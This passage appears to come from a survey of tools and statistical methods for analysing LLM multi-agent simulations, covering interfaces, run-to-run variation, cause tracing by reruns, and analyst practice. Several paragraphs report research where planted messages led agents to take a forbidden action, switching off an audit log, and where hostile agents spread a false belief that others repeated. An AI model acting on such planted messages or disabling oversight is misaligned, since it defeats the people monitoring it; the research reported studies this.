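The prompt includes the memories that John's program retrieved. If the group had agreed on a limit of 10 tons and the agreement isn't among those memories, the program failed to retrieve it. If the agreement is there, the model chose a larger catch despite having it in the prompt. A graph of fish doesn't show which of these happened, but a reader can find out by opening the prompt with one click.

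The system in *SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) also gives access to the text, but offers less help in choosing what to read. It simulates conversations such as job negotiations, and its web interface has separate tabs for scenarios, characters and episodes. Each episode contains the full interaction, followed by a model's scores and the reasoning for each score, so an analyst can check a score against the conversation on the same page. As described, the system is closer to an archive than to linked views, because no chart leads to the episodes. In the paper's hiring example, highly agreeable candidates reached a deal in 95 per cent of negotiations and disagreeable ones in none. To find where the failed negotiations broke down, an analyst would have to open them one by one.

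The dashboard in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite strengths. Orlando and colleagues simulated an influence campaign on a social network, in which 10 agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary users. The analyst can play back the network over time and switch between follows, reshares, replies and likes. Other panels chart how many agents have adopted the hashtag, how much each group interacts with the others, and which accounts are most influential. Orlando and colleagues say the dashboard also displays the content agents produce, but the four panels they describe in detail contain only controls, networks, charts and statistics.

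Those panels show when the hashtag spread but not what the agents meant by it. Half of the ordinary users oppose the campaign's message, and an opponent who posts the hashtag to mock the candidate would raise the adoption curve as much as a convert would. The analyst has to read the posts to tell the mockers from the converts.

The chart of interactions between groups also has the denominator problem, because it shows each group's interactions as shares of that group's own total. Suppose the campaigners make 50 reshares and send 60 per cent of them to one another, while the ordinary users make 1,000 and send 10 per cent to the campaigners. The first cell looks six times as strong as the second, but it represents 30 reshares and the second represents 100.

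### Showing all the text at once

The opposite approach is to leave out the overview and show every output in full, arranged so that the analyst can scan and compare them. The analyst then judges what is typical without relying on an algorithm, and may notice something that nobody had thought to label. For example, if several agents describe Sam in identical words, an analyst with all the answers on one page would almost certainly notice, but a scanner for opinions of him would miss it.

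Reading the full text works best for short answers to the same question. If all 25 agents in Smallville answer a belief probe in about 20 words each, an analyst can read all 500 words in about two minutes. Checking clusters and charts would take longer. Full text is also better when the analyst doesn't yet know which categories to use, or has reason to distrust the labels.

Someone could reasonably read the full output of a single important run. Piatti and colleagues estimate that a 12-month GovSim run produces 124,000 tokens, which is roughly 93,000 words or six hours of reading. But they repeated each simulation five times and tested 15 models in three scenarios, and nobody could read all of that or remember it well enough to compare the runs. Questions about timing and spread are difficult even within one run, because the relevant lines may be hours of reading apart. For these questions,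 an overview is worth the information it loses.

The two designs can also be used one after the other. Many interfaces apply filters and then open the remaining items one at a time in a pop-up window, so the reader has to remember each one while looking at the next. With only 12 remarks left after filtering, the program could print them all in one column, in order, with the listener's name beside each. The reader would then see Tom's complaint to Isabella and his praise to John on the same screen.

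## Comparing outputs, agents and repeated runs

Reading all 12 of Tom's remarks about the election tells an analyst only what Tom said in one run. If the simulation starts again with the same agents and prompts, he may tell Isabella that he likes Sam Moore, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random and each word influences the ones after it. The other agents also react to what he says.

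Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied this process in 60,000 attempts at programming tasks, with ten attempts at each task in every set-up. Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1 per cent of the text. In one pair, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt, the agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code more generally, searched a whole directory and solved the task.

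Both attempts ran at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely word. However, rounding errors and the way a server batches requests can change which word that is. In these experiments, a temperature of zero delayed the first difference but did not prevent it.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each. The models mostly used the same tools in the same order across runs, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The details they passed to those tools matched less well (0.69), and their final messages were word-for-word identical less than 5 per cent of the time. Vague requests led to more variation than precise ones, and simulated agents usually get vague instructions.

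Judgements can also vary between runs, more with some models than others. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports a persuasion experiment run three times with eight models. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement all three times in 89.8 per cent of cases, but MiniMax-M2.5 did so in only 58.5 per cent. An analyst who compares runs will find different wording almost everywhere, and has to work out where the agent's position also differs.

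### Three answers from Tom

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, built an interface that shows many outputs on one page and marks what they have in common. Suppose an analyst asks Tom about Sam at the end of three runs and gets these answers:

| Run | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sam works hard for the town. | I will vote for him. |
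| 2 | Sam works hard for this community. | I will not vote for him. |
| 3 | He seems out of touch. | I will not vote for him. |

The Exact Matches feature finds the longest stretch of text that each pair of answers shares. It splits stretches that cross a sentence boundary and drops any shorter than three words. Here, that leaves "I will not vote for him", "Sam works hard for" and "vote for him". The feature then ranks these by length and by how many answers contain them, and gives each of the top stretches its own colour. People mostly used it to judge how consistent a model was, although many matches were stock phrases such as "However, it is important to note".

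Unique Words highlights the five most distinctive words in each answer, which are those that are frequent in that answer and rare in the others. The program first removes very common words, and lists of such words often include "not". It could therefore highlight "town" and "community" but omit the "not" that reverses Tom's vote.

Positional Diction Clustering (PDC) groups sentences that have similar wording and come at a similar point in their answers. It works as follows:

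1. Split every answer into sentences, and put each sentence in a group of its own.
2. Calculate the text similarity of every pair of sentences, X and Y:

   text similarity = (words of X that appear in Y + words of Y that appear in X) / (words in X + words in Y)

3. Go through the pairs from most to least similar, and give each pair a score:

   score = 1.5 × text similarity + position similarity

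4. If the score is above 1.2, consider merging the two sentences' groups. Merge them only if at least 70 per cent of the sentences in the new group come from different answers.
5. Order the groups by where their sentences typically occur.

The two refusals to vote for Sam are identical, so their text similarity is 1. If sentences in the same place also get 1 for position, the pair scores 2.5 and the program merges them. All five words of "I will vote for him" appear in the six-word refusal, so their text similarity is 10/11. That pair scores 2.36, and the sentence joins the same group. The two sentences about hard work share four of their six words and score 2.0, so they form another group. "He seems out of touch" shares no words with the other opening sentences, so it scores 1.0 with each of them and stays alone.

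If Tom had said "Sam is out of touch" in run 3, the single word "Sam" would have raised the score to 1.27, and PDC would have grouped the criticism with the praise. In answers this short, position contributes so much to the score that the wording hardly matters. Gero and colleagues also found PDC unsuitable for answers of one or two sentences.

The interface can display the groups in two layouts. The grid layout shows every answer in full in a table. The user chooses what the rows and columns represent, such as agents and runs. Sentences in the same group have the same colour, so all three of Tom's statements about voting would match, even though one contradicts the others. This could mislead a reader. One participant in Gero and colleagues' study stopped reading a sentence in full once its colour marked it as similar to earlier ones.

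The interleaved layout splits the answers into sentences and prints each group together, one sentence per line. The program prints a word in grey if it matches the word in the same place on the line above. If the two refusals come first, the second is entirely grey. In the next line, "I will vote for him", only "I will" is grey, because the missing "not" shifts every later word by one place. The odd answer stands out, but the reader no longer sees what Tom said just before it. One participant, who was studying how people might confuse two trademarks, needed the surrounding text to understand a sentence.

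### Why show the whole text

Gero and colleagues designed these features for tens to hundreds of outputs, which they call the "mesoscale". They had interviewed eight people who worked with language models. All eight read outputs by hand because they had not been able to tell from automatic scores which model or prompt would suit their purpose. A summary could also leave out the differences they cared about. It is feasible to show every output at this scale because answers to the same prompt tend to repeat one another, and the highlighting helps people skim the repetition.

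People can usually read fewer than ten outputs without help, and they tend to use formal labelling when they have thousands. Sets between these sizes can reveal things that a handful would probably miss. One participant discovered that her prompt failed once in 50 outputs, which was often enough to break the application she was planning. In a controlled study, people found more differences between two models when they used these features than when they used a plain list. But PDC highlighted nothing in a set of stories and poems that varied too much, and in other sets it highlighted so much that the groups were hard to tell apart.

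*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead merges the outputs into a single graph. Each output is a path from left to right, and paths join wherever the outputs use the same or similar words. People who used the graph were better at judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but a plain list was better for questions about their content. An analyst could therefore use a graph to see how much Tom's answers vary, and a list to find the runs in which he opposes Sam.

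### Lining up whole runs

Whole runs are harder to compare than answers to a single question, because the tenth message in one run may correspond to the fortieth in another. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a tool that measures how much each pair of runs differs and shows the results as a grid, with 20 runs for each model. The grid can show which runs are unusual, but the analyst still has to find where the runs diverged.

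*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding that point, designed for developers of agent teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs the rest. The tool aligns runs by information nodes, which are milestones that recur across runs. A team reaches a node when it obtains a piece of information it needs, by any method. For example, "Found the Nvidia share price" is the same node whether an agent read the price on a website or wrote a program to fetch it.

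InconLens proposes the nodes and the developer edits them:

1. The tool extracts the orchestrator's messages from each run, because these describe the task's progress with less clutter than the other agents' logs.
2. It turns each message into an embedding and cuts the run wherever the similarity between neighbouring messages falls below a threshold.
3. A language model summarises each segment, and the tool combines summaries that are nearly the same. The results are candidate nodes.
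4. The developer renames, merges, splits, adds or deletes nodes. Only the nodes that the developer confirms go into the analysis.

A language model then judges which nodes each run completed and suggests which nodes depend on others. The developer can correct these dependencies. The runs now share reference points, so a run that found a price in two steps lines up with one that needed fifteen.

The tool has four linked views. The Task Summary View lists the runs, their outcomes and the nodes each one completed, and developers can also edit the nodes there. The Information Node View is a flow diagram in which thicker bands represent more runs. Green bands are successful transitions between nodes, red ones are failures, and orange ones are failures the agents recovered from. Clicking a band opens the Action View, which contains groups of similar actions, a model-written summary of common errors,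 and a row of coloured blocks for each run showing which agent acted when. The Agent Log View contains the original records.

Yan and colleagues demonstrate InconLens on five runs of Magentic-One, the Microsoft system that DiLLS also used. The task was to work out which shares to buy and sell to rebalance an investment portfolio. The analyst in the demonstration was one of five developers whose interviews had shaped the tool's design. All five runs had failed, so she could learn very little from their final outcomes, but the nodes showed that they had failed at different stages.

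Some runs had trouble finding local files. Others got stuck looking up prices because the web-browsing agent kept returning to the same sites. The runs that got further switched to writing a program to fetch the data. In the original logs, the analyst found that the websites had eventually blocked the browsing agent with a CAPTCHA. She suggested that the orchestrator should detect such stalls and change strategy sooner.

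Yan and colleagues also interviewed five other experts, who each worked through the same portfolio case in a session of about 70 minutes. The experts liked having nodes as shared checkpoints and rated their workload as low, with averages between 2.2 and 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. One said that the tool saved a huge amount of time. But the study did not compare InconLens with another tool or measure the speed or accuracy of the diagnoses, so it shows only that experts could use InconLens and found it helpful.

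Another risk is wrongly judging which nodes have been completed. Yan and colleagues also warn that common nodes are hard to find when runs take very different paths. Broad nodes hide important details, and narrow ones may occur in only one run.

### When there is no correct answer

Some nodes would work in Smallville. For example, an analyst could align the runs on the moment when Tom learns that Sam is running for mayor, then compare what Tom says just afterward, even if he hears the news on different days. Smallville has no orchestrator, so the analyst would have to find this moment in Tom's memory entries. For systems of this kind, Yan and colleagues suggest having agents report what they know and intend, which would amount to probing their beliefs.

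The red and green bands would make less sense for agents' opinions. A portfolio program either works or doesn't, so a red band marks something to repair. If Tom opposes Sam in six runs and supports him in four, neither result is a failure. An analyst who asks what went wrong in the four runs is assuming that Tom should oppose Sam.

The spread across runs is then part of the finding. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated forum and warns against averaging away the variation between them. If Tom's stance is −0.7 in six runs and +0.7 in the other four, the average is −0.14, which suggests mild opposition even though he wasn't mildly opposed in any run. A chart with one dot per run would avoid this mistake.

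Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, give an example in which a single run would have been very misleading. They rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents repeatedly choose between two letters, M and Q, and earn points when their choices match. Agents with no history chose M 68 per cent of the time, but only 7 of 20 full runs settled on M, a result they could not distinguish from a coin toss. Each run produced a clear convention, so someone who saw only one could have written a convincing explanation of why that letter won.

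Some findings do recur when a simulation is repeated. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. The agents had no task and could talk to anyone. In every run, they contacted many others before settling into a few lasting pairs, and 32 of the 37 overall measures were stable across runs. The particular pairs were less predictable. Pairs that formed in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as expected from the agents' general sociability alone, but Alisch and colleagues found this effect with only one combination of model and personas. It is much safer to claim that agents tend to pair off than that two particular agents will become close.

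Alisch and colleagues also saved copies of the agents at fixed times and questioned the copies outside the simulation. An analyst could use them to find out where a disagreement comes from. If ten copies of Tom from the same moment all oppose Sam, but copies from another run support him, the events of the two runs probably explain the difference. If copies from the same moment disagree, Tom has no settled position at that point, and searching the transcript for the event that changed his mind makes little sense.

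### Six runs out of ten

Suppose the analyst runs Smallville ten times, asks Tom the same question at the end of each run, and finds that he opposes Sam in six. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often Tom opposes Sam. If he were equally likely to oppose Sam or not in each run, he would still oppose him in at least six of the ten about 38 per cent of the time.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the share that a very large number of runs would produce:

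interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the top of the fraction is 0.792 ± 0.359 and the bottom is 1.384. The interval runs from 31 to 83 per cent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share about 95 per cent of the time.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples, because the usual textbook formula performs badly on them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes. If Tom opposes Sam in all ten runs, for example, the textbook interval is 100 to 100 per cent, as if no other result were possible, while the Wilson interval is 72 to 100 per cent.

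A report of the original result might read:

> Tom opposed Sam's candidacy at the end of 6 of 10 runs (60 per cent; 95 per cent Wilson interval 31 to 83 per cent). He supported it in 3 runs and gave no clear answer in 1.

The report should also give the question's exact wording, the model version and the starting conditions. It should include the results of the other four runs, because "6 of 10" would mean something different if Tom had been undecided in all four.

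The sample size is the number of runs. Asking ten copies of Tom in each of the ten runs would produce 100 answers, but the copies within a run share one history, so the analyst would still have only ten independent histories. The 25 agents in a run aren't independent either, because they talk to one another. Downes and colleagues want researchers to state both the number of runs and the unit over which they measure variation. In 37 per cent of the published simulations they assessed, a reader could not determine the number of runs.

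Comparisons between conditions need even more runs. Tom might oppose Sam in 6 of 10 runs with one news feed and in 2 of 10 with another. Even if the feed had no effect, a gap at least that wide would appear about 17 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Ask WhAI used three runs for each order of specialists, which leaves even more room for chance.

If 60 out of 100 runs gave the same result, the interval would narrow to 50–69 per cent. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation costs $5 a run, so the extra 90 runs would cost $450.

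However, more runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. When Downes and colleagues changed the instructions so that the model answered as a player instead of an outside observer, all 20 runs settled on M. They also cite *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), in which presenting the same persona as prose, a list or a table changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points with one model but only about one point with another. An analyst planning 100 runs may therefore learn more from ten runs of each of ten reasonable prompts than from 100 runs of one.

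## Finding out why an agent said something

In a hypothetical Smallville run, Tom tells John that he won't vote for Sam Moore, and an analyst wants to know what led Tom to say this. The log may record that the prompt behind the remark included a memory of Isabella criticising Sam at lunch, which is a logged dependency. If it doesn't, a program can search for earlier texts that resemble the remark and propose them as causes, but these are guesses based on similarity. The analyst can also go back to the moment before Tom spoke, remove Isabella's criticism and generate his answer again to see whether it changes.

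The logged dependency shows that the model received Isabella's words, but their similarity to his is only a resemblance. The analyst needs the rerun to find out whether her words affected what he said.

### Cause tracing in AgentLens

AgentLens uses both the log and similarity. Some agent programs index their memories, so when an agent uses a memory, AgentLens can trace it to the step that created it. Lu and colleagues call these links explicit causes.

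Many influences leave no such record, so AgentLens looks for them by comparing the log texts of two steps, using the same cosine similarity measure it uses to divide up an agent's day. If the similarity is above a threshold, the tool treats the earlier step as a possible, or "implicit", cause of the later one. When the user clicks on a step, orange lines connect it to its possible causes. A low threshold produces too many lines to read, but raising it too far hides real causes. Lu and colleagues chose the threshold in advance, and some users wanted to change it.

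In the AgentLens eavesdropping example, Sam learned of Isabella's party by overhearing her talk with Giorgio. A tool that tracked only the conversations each agent took part in would have missed this. The log is enough to trace how Sam heard the news, because his program stores what it perceives nearby, including that talk. Another AgentLens user found that an agent could observe Isabella through a wall, and that this had influenced its later decisions.

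It is harder to explain why Sam didn't join in. The log lists every fact in his prompt as a dependency of his decision, including that he didn't know Giorgio well. Any of these facts could have been decisive, or none of them, if the model nearly always declines to interrupt. The analyst could check whether knowing Giorgio mattered by telling the model that Sam knows him well and asking it again several times.

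### False links and missed links

Two texts can be alike without one causing the other. Before an election, most conversations about Sam use the same few words, so Tom's remark will resemble many that he never heard. Repetition also creates false links. Suppose Isabella calls Sam out of touch in front of Tom and Yuriko, and Yuriko later repeats it to John. Yuriko's version may most closely match what Tom says that evening, although he got the idea from Isabella. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) addresses this problem by instructing the language model that chooses between possible sources to reject any that merely repeat or relay something.

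The analyst can rule out many suspected causes by checking the prompts. Apart from what the model learned in training, information reaches an agent only through its prompts. If Yuriko's remark never reached Tom's prompts, directly or through anyone else, it didn't cause what he said.

Similarity also misses causes. "Sam forgot my name again" might well lead to "he won't be getting my vote", but the sentences have little in common. Other causes work through several steps. In an example from *Tokengeist* (2026), a customer-service agent promised a full travel insurance refund at turn 28. A simple trace stopped at turn 27, but the promise depended on a decision at turn 24. That decision combined the customer's health reason from turn 23 with an insurance record from turn 9, which the agent had found using an ID the customer gave at turn 3.

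An agent sometimes says something because it lacks information. For example, an agent named Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election because his program failed to retrieve the relevant memory. A similarity search can't link his answer to a memory search that returned nothing useful.

### Asking a model to find the cause

A complete log links a remark to everything in the prompt, though most of that text may have had no effect. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed single messages between agents, or shuffled their words, then kept everything else fixed and compared the receiver's answers. For one small model, 5.7 per cent of messages corrected a wrong answer and 1.2 per cent made a right answer wrong. The other 93 per cent didn't change whether the answer was right.

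A language model can also narrow down the candidates by reading the transcript and naming the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) objects that this is only pattern-matching, and cites an earlier benchmark on which the best method found the responsible step about 14 per cent of the time. Newer models can do far better. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) planted messages that together supported a forbidden action, such as switching off an audit log. GPT-6 Astra named exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 conversations.

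However, recognising which messages support an action is different from knowing whether they led the agent to act. When Astra predicted whether the agent would act, it scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score calculated from the acting model's own probabilities reached 0.98, which is partly expected because that model made the decision.

*DCFA* (2026) has a model judge whether an event would plausibly still have happened if an earlier one had been different. The judgment is a guess, because the agents are never rerun.

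In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) make a reasonable case for avoiding reruns, which are costly and change the later conversation. Their method infers from a single transcript how much each agent contributed. In a medical task with three agents, its ranking agreed closely with one based on reruns (a correlation of 0.81) and needed 86 per cent fewer calls to the model. However, they chose a task simple enough for the two methods to be compared, and a simulated town where many agents gossip is not that simple.

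### Resetting and editing a run

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Epperson, Fourney and colleagues first interviewed five Microsoft developers who built agent teams. One task could produce 50 to 100 or more messages, which the developers read afterwards in a single text file. They couldn't rewind a run or change a message partway through. To test a new instruction, they had to restart the run, and the original error might not come back.

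The resulting tool, AGDebugger, shows the message history beside controls for pausing a run, sending new messages and advancing one message at a time. It saves every agent's state before each message is processed. The user can go back to any message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there.

Each reset starts a new session and keeps the old one. An overview shows every session as a column of small rectangles, one per message, which the user can colour by type, sender or recipient. A dash marks where a new session branches off, and the messages shared with the previous session appear faded. The user can see whether different agents took over after the edit, and can click on a rectangle to read the message.

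The saved states are approximate. For an agent that browses the web, the tool restores the page's address and scroll position, but not everything the page was doing, and a reset can't undo actions like sending an email. A simulated town is easier to restore because nearly everything in it is part of the program.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with 14 people, using failed runs of Magentic-One. In the first part, six people looked for errors in two runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that lacked resets and the overview. They described the errors equally well with both, but five of the six preferred the full tool. When using it, they read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before trying any edits.

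In the second part, eight other people received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the right answer. They made 24 edits:

| Kind of edit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More specific instructions | 14 | Sort the baseball table by walks, then report the first row |
| Simpler instructions | 5 | Find the player, without also asking for his statistics |
| A different plan | 5 | Look for a programming library that has the statistics |

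Only two of the eight got the right answer, although they rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. Those two had edited messages near the start of the run. People were often unsure whether an edit had worked, because the model might have answered differently anyway. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. *DoVer* (2025) automates part of this work by turning guesses about a failure into edits and replaying the run with them.

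These edits were meant to repair a run, and a successful repair doesn't necessarily explain the failure. If the analyst inserts a message saying that Sam saved a child from drowning, Tom may decide to vote for Sam, but this doesn't show why Tom opposed him before. To find that out, the analyst has to remove or change something that was already in the run, as Ask WhAI does when it reruns a medical encounter with altered evidence.

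### Linking a command to what follows

*GOD* (Luo and Guan, 2026) presents a control room for the operator of a simulated town, with a map, a replay and two commands. ASK puts a question to one agent, a group or the whole town without changing the world. INTERVENE changes the next step, for example by announcing a volcanic eruption or sending agents to the library. The program saves each command with its target, wording, result and time, and displays it beside the matching simulation step. Someone who opens the replay later can see when a rumour came from the operator rather than an agent.

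Luo and Guan checked these records in 14 runs with interventions, using 22 agents on a university campus. After a command to move, 78 of 84 targeted agents had the right destination in their records. All six misses came from one run in which the program could not find a path to the gymnasium. When they asked agents about their current state, 169 of 182 answers matched a saved location or action. The researchers did not test whether the control room helps people.

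The record shows the order of events, but the analyst still needs to compare agents that received a command with agents that didn't. Of the 224 agents that had received no command to move, 23 were also at the destination or heading there, some because they were already there. The evidence is stronger for public announcements, because none of the 140 answers given before an event mentioned it, and agents have little reason to bring up something like a volcano unless it has been announced.

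The movement commands also show why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence. The commands go straight to the route-planning program, so the agent never decides whether to obey them. If the operator then asks the agent why it is in the library, the language model produces a reason even though it didn't decide to go there.

### Twenty runs with a message and twenty without

To test whether Isabella's criticism at lunch led to Tom's remark that evening, the analyst could do the following:

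1. Restore the saved state from just before Tom answers John.
2. Generate Tom's answer 20 times with the prompt unchanged.
3. Remove Isabella's criticism, along with any memory or reflection that came from it, and generate 20 more answers.
4. Mix up the 40 answers and have someone label each one as opposing Sam or not.

The unchanged runs are necessary because the original answer is only one sample. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs of agent teams three times each, without edits, using the same settings and a temperature of zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents in a social deduction game, therefore compares every edited replay with unedited replays from the same point.

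Suppose Tom opposes Sam in 16 of the 20 unchanged runs. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for that proportion is 58 to 92 per cent. The table gives three possible results for runs without Isabella's criticism. Its last column shows the chance, from Fisher's exact test, of a gap at least as wide as the one in that row if removing the criticism had no effect.

| Opposes Sam without the criticism | 95 per cent interval | Chance of such a gap |
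|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39–78 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 9 of 20 | 26–66 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 6 of 20 | 15–52 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

If the number of runs in which Tom opposes Sam falls from 16 out of 20 to 12, the change is unconvincing, and a fall to 9 is borderline. Chidichimo, who also used 20 samples per condition, counted a predicted reduction as confirmed only if the rate fell by at least half and the two 95 per cent intervals didn't overlap. By that standard, Tom would have to oppose Sam in 7 runs or fewer.

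The standard should be stricter if the analyst has tried many messages. If 30 remarks had no effect, testing each at the 5 per cent level would still produce one or two apparent causes by chance. The analyst should repeat the test on the best candidate with fresh runs and report only the new result.

Removing a message also shortens the prompt and removes the sign that someone spoke to the agent. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) controls for this with a condition that uses a fixed dummy message in the same format. Here, a third set of 20 runs could replace the criticism with a remark from Isabella about the weather. If Tom's opposition falls as far with this remark as it does with no message, the content of Isabella's criticism probably mattered.

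The starting point also affects what the test measures. Restarting from the evening tests the effect of the criticism on one answer. Restarting from lunch also includes indirect effects, such as Tom complaining to Yuriko and Yuriko agreeing with him, but more can change by chance over the afternoon. The analyst can reduce this noise by holding everything before the edit fixed, as Luan and colleagues do by feeding the agents their recorded responses up to a chosen point. Their method reproduced the original failure in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 68 per cent for complete restarts, and the advantage was larger when they could hold more of the history fixed. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) also reuses the original random draws after an edit, though this requires control over how the model picks its words.

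### Changing a rule for every agent

Some questions concern the whole town, such as whether habitually copying their neighbours makes people more generous. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) investigate such questions by adding one sentence to every agent's profile and comparing the run with one that lacks the sentence but uses the same model, starting conditions and other text. They repeat the comparison with different models and wordings, then read the transcripts to see whether the agents behaved as the proposed explanation requires.

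Of 23 rules tried in four simulated worlds, 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction. One world was a street of 32 homes, where 5.8 per cent of white households and 3.4 per cent of Black households left per half-year. Adding a sentence saying that the family would rather not live where most neighbours were "not your own kind" raised the rates to 11.2 and 5.2 per cent, widening the gap from 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points.

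The transcripts sometimes contradicted the explanation even when the outcome had changed as predicted. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, agents told that they tend to do what the people around them are doing gave 1.76 credits more on average. Generosity spreading from agent to agent doesn't explain most of this increase, because it was already there in the first round, before anyone had seen what others gave. Being told this had apparently made the agents more generous. Copying might still have mattered in later rounds, but the researchers would have to change what the agents could see to test that.

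Wording strongly affected some results. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of a rule about disliking unequal outcomes, and half of them moved contributions in the direction opposite to the prediction. Another rule lost about two thirds of its effect when they moved it from the end of the profile to near the beginning. An analyst who rewrites Isabella's criticism instead of deleting it should therefore try several versions.

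### What a rerun cannot settle

Suppose Yuriko had also told Tom that Sam was out of touch. If either her criticism or Isabella's is enough to turn Tom against Sam, removing just one changes little, and an analyst who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. In Chidichimo's conversations with three interchangeable messages, removing the most important one left the rate of forbidden actions at 99 per cent, while removing a selected group reduced it to 10 per cent.

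The same thing happened with false beliefs. In a scheduling task, hostile agents kept claiming that a participant was away travelling. Other agents that had accepted the claim repeated it in 58 per cent of their answers when asked again. Removing the most important message lowered this only to 50 per cent. Chidichimo's method lowered it to 2 per cent, but had to remove about half of the conversation. Removing the same number of messages at random left it at 41 per cent, so it mattered which messages were removed, as well as how many.

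The analyst can also test each message alone, with the other candidates removed, to find such groups. Isabella's criticism may be enough to turn Tom against Sam even though it isn't necessary. Testing every combination soon takes many model calls, since eight messages form 255 possible groups. Chidichimo shortlists at most eight messages and scores the groups using the model's word probabilities, which takes far fewer calls than sampling 20 answers for each group but requires access to those probabilities.

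Even a clear result doesn't fully explain the original remark. If Tom opposes Sam in 16 of 20 runs with Isabella's criticism and 6 of 20 without it, he sometimes opposes Sam for other reasons. Sampling error aside, his opposition depended on the criticism in at least 10 of the 16 runs, but the analyst can't tell whether it did in the original run.

An edit can also make the scene unnatural. If the analyst deletes Isabella's criticism but leaves Tom's reply, "I suppose you're right", Tom is agreeing with nothing. John may refer to the missing conversation, or a summary in Tom's memory may still mention it. The model's answer may then be a reaction to this gap, which would never have arisen in the simulation. The analyst can avoid the gap by replacing the criticism with something Isabella could plausibly have said, but the result then depends on the replacement. If she praises Sam instead and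 Tom's answer changes, the cause could be either the praise or the missing criticism.

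## How analysts search, and the mistakes they make

A rerun can show whether Isabella's criticism changed Tom's answer, but first the analyst has to suspect that it did. Analysts form such suspicions by reading, searching and clicking through displays, and they do this in quite different ways. Researchers have interviewed and watched people doing this kind of work. They have also measured how often people report patterns that aren't real and how readily they trust a misleading chart.

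### Printouts, spreadsheets and notes

The eight language-model users whom Gero and colleagues interviewed had each improvised a method of reading outputs. Some compared two or three outputs at a time. One start-up founder printed a thousand, read them all, noted which ones worked for the intended use, and chose a model on that basis. Another founder put a few people in a conference room with a lot of outputs and had them read everything. He particularly wanted to catch the rare bad ones, because they could make users lose trust in the company.

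Many of the eight kept outputs in a spreadsheet, which made them easier to read and share. Kahng and colleagues learned from Google engineers that long texts are hard to compare in a spreadsheet, and that some of the engineers picked rows at random to read instead of sorting by score.

These methods suit answers that make sense on their own. Developers of agent teams have a harder job, because one step may only make sense in the light of another much earlier in the log. Sheng and colleagues interviewed eight of them, including a founder who had led five such projects, and found three common steps in how they diagnose a failure:

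1. They form an overall picture of what the agents did. The developer of a stock analysis system first checked that it had read the news, then fetched past prices, and then combined the two. The details meant little if that order was wrong.
2. They look for the failure. Several didn't know where to start, and similar steps could be far apart in the log.
3. They interpret the failure in context. An agent may have carried out a sensible step badly, or it may have taken a step that could never have helped, and these need different repairs.

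All eight found the first step mentally demanding. Some took notes and reconstructed the agents' plans by hand. One of the eight often had to work out whether the agents had done what they planned, since the log didn't record this. An analyst of Smallville could follow the same steps, but in the second would usually look for a change of opinion or a contradiction instead of a failure.

### Six people using LLM Comparator

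Interviews depend on what people remember about their work, so it helps to watch them work as well. LLM Comparator, Google's tool for comparing two models' answers, attracted over 400 users in its first three months, who analysed more than 1,000 comparisons. These figures show demand for the tool but reveal little about how people used it, so Kahng and colleagues asked six engineers, researchers and data scientists to think aloud while examining a comparison they had recently run. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, including an interview and a tutorial.

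Two of the six analysts spent a lot of time reading examples, especially at the start. One sorted the table to find the prompts on which their own model had scored worst. They noticed that their model had answered a coding question with only code, while the other model had added an explanation. They filtered for coding prompts, found several similar cases, then saw that the cluster "Provide clear explanations" contained many more entries for the other model. The second analyst hid the score column and predicted the automatic judge's scores.

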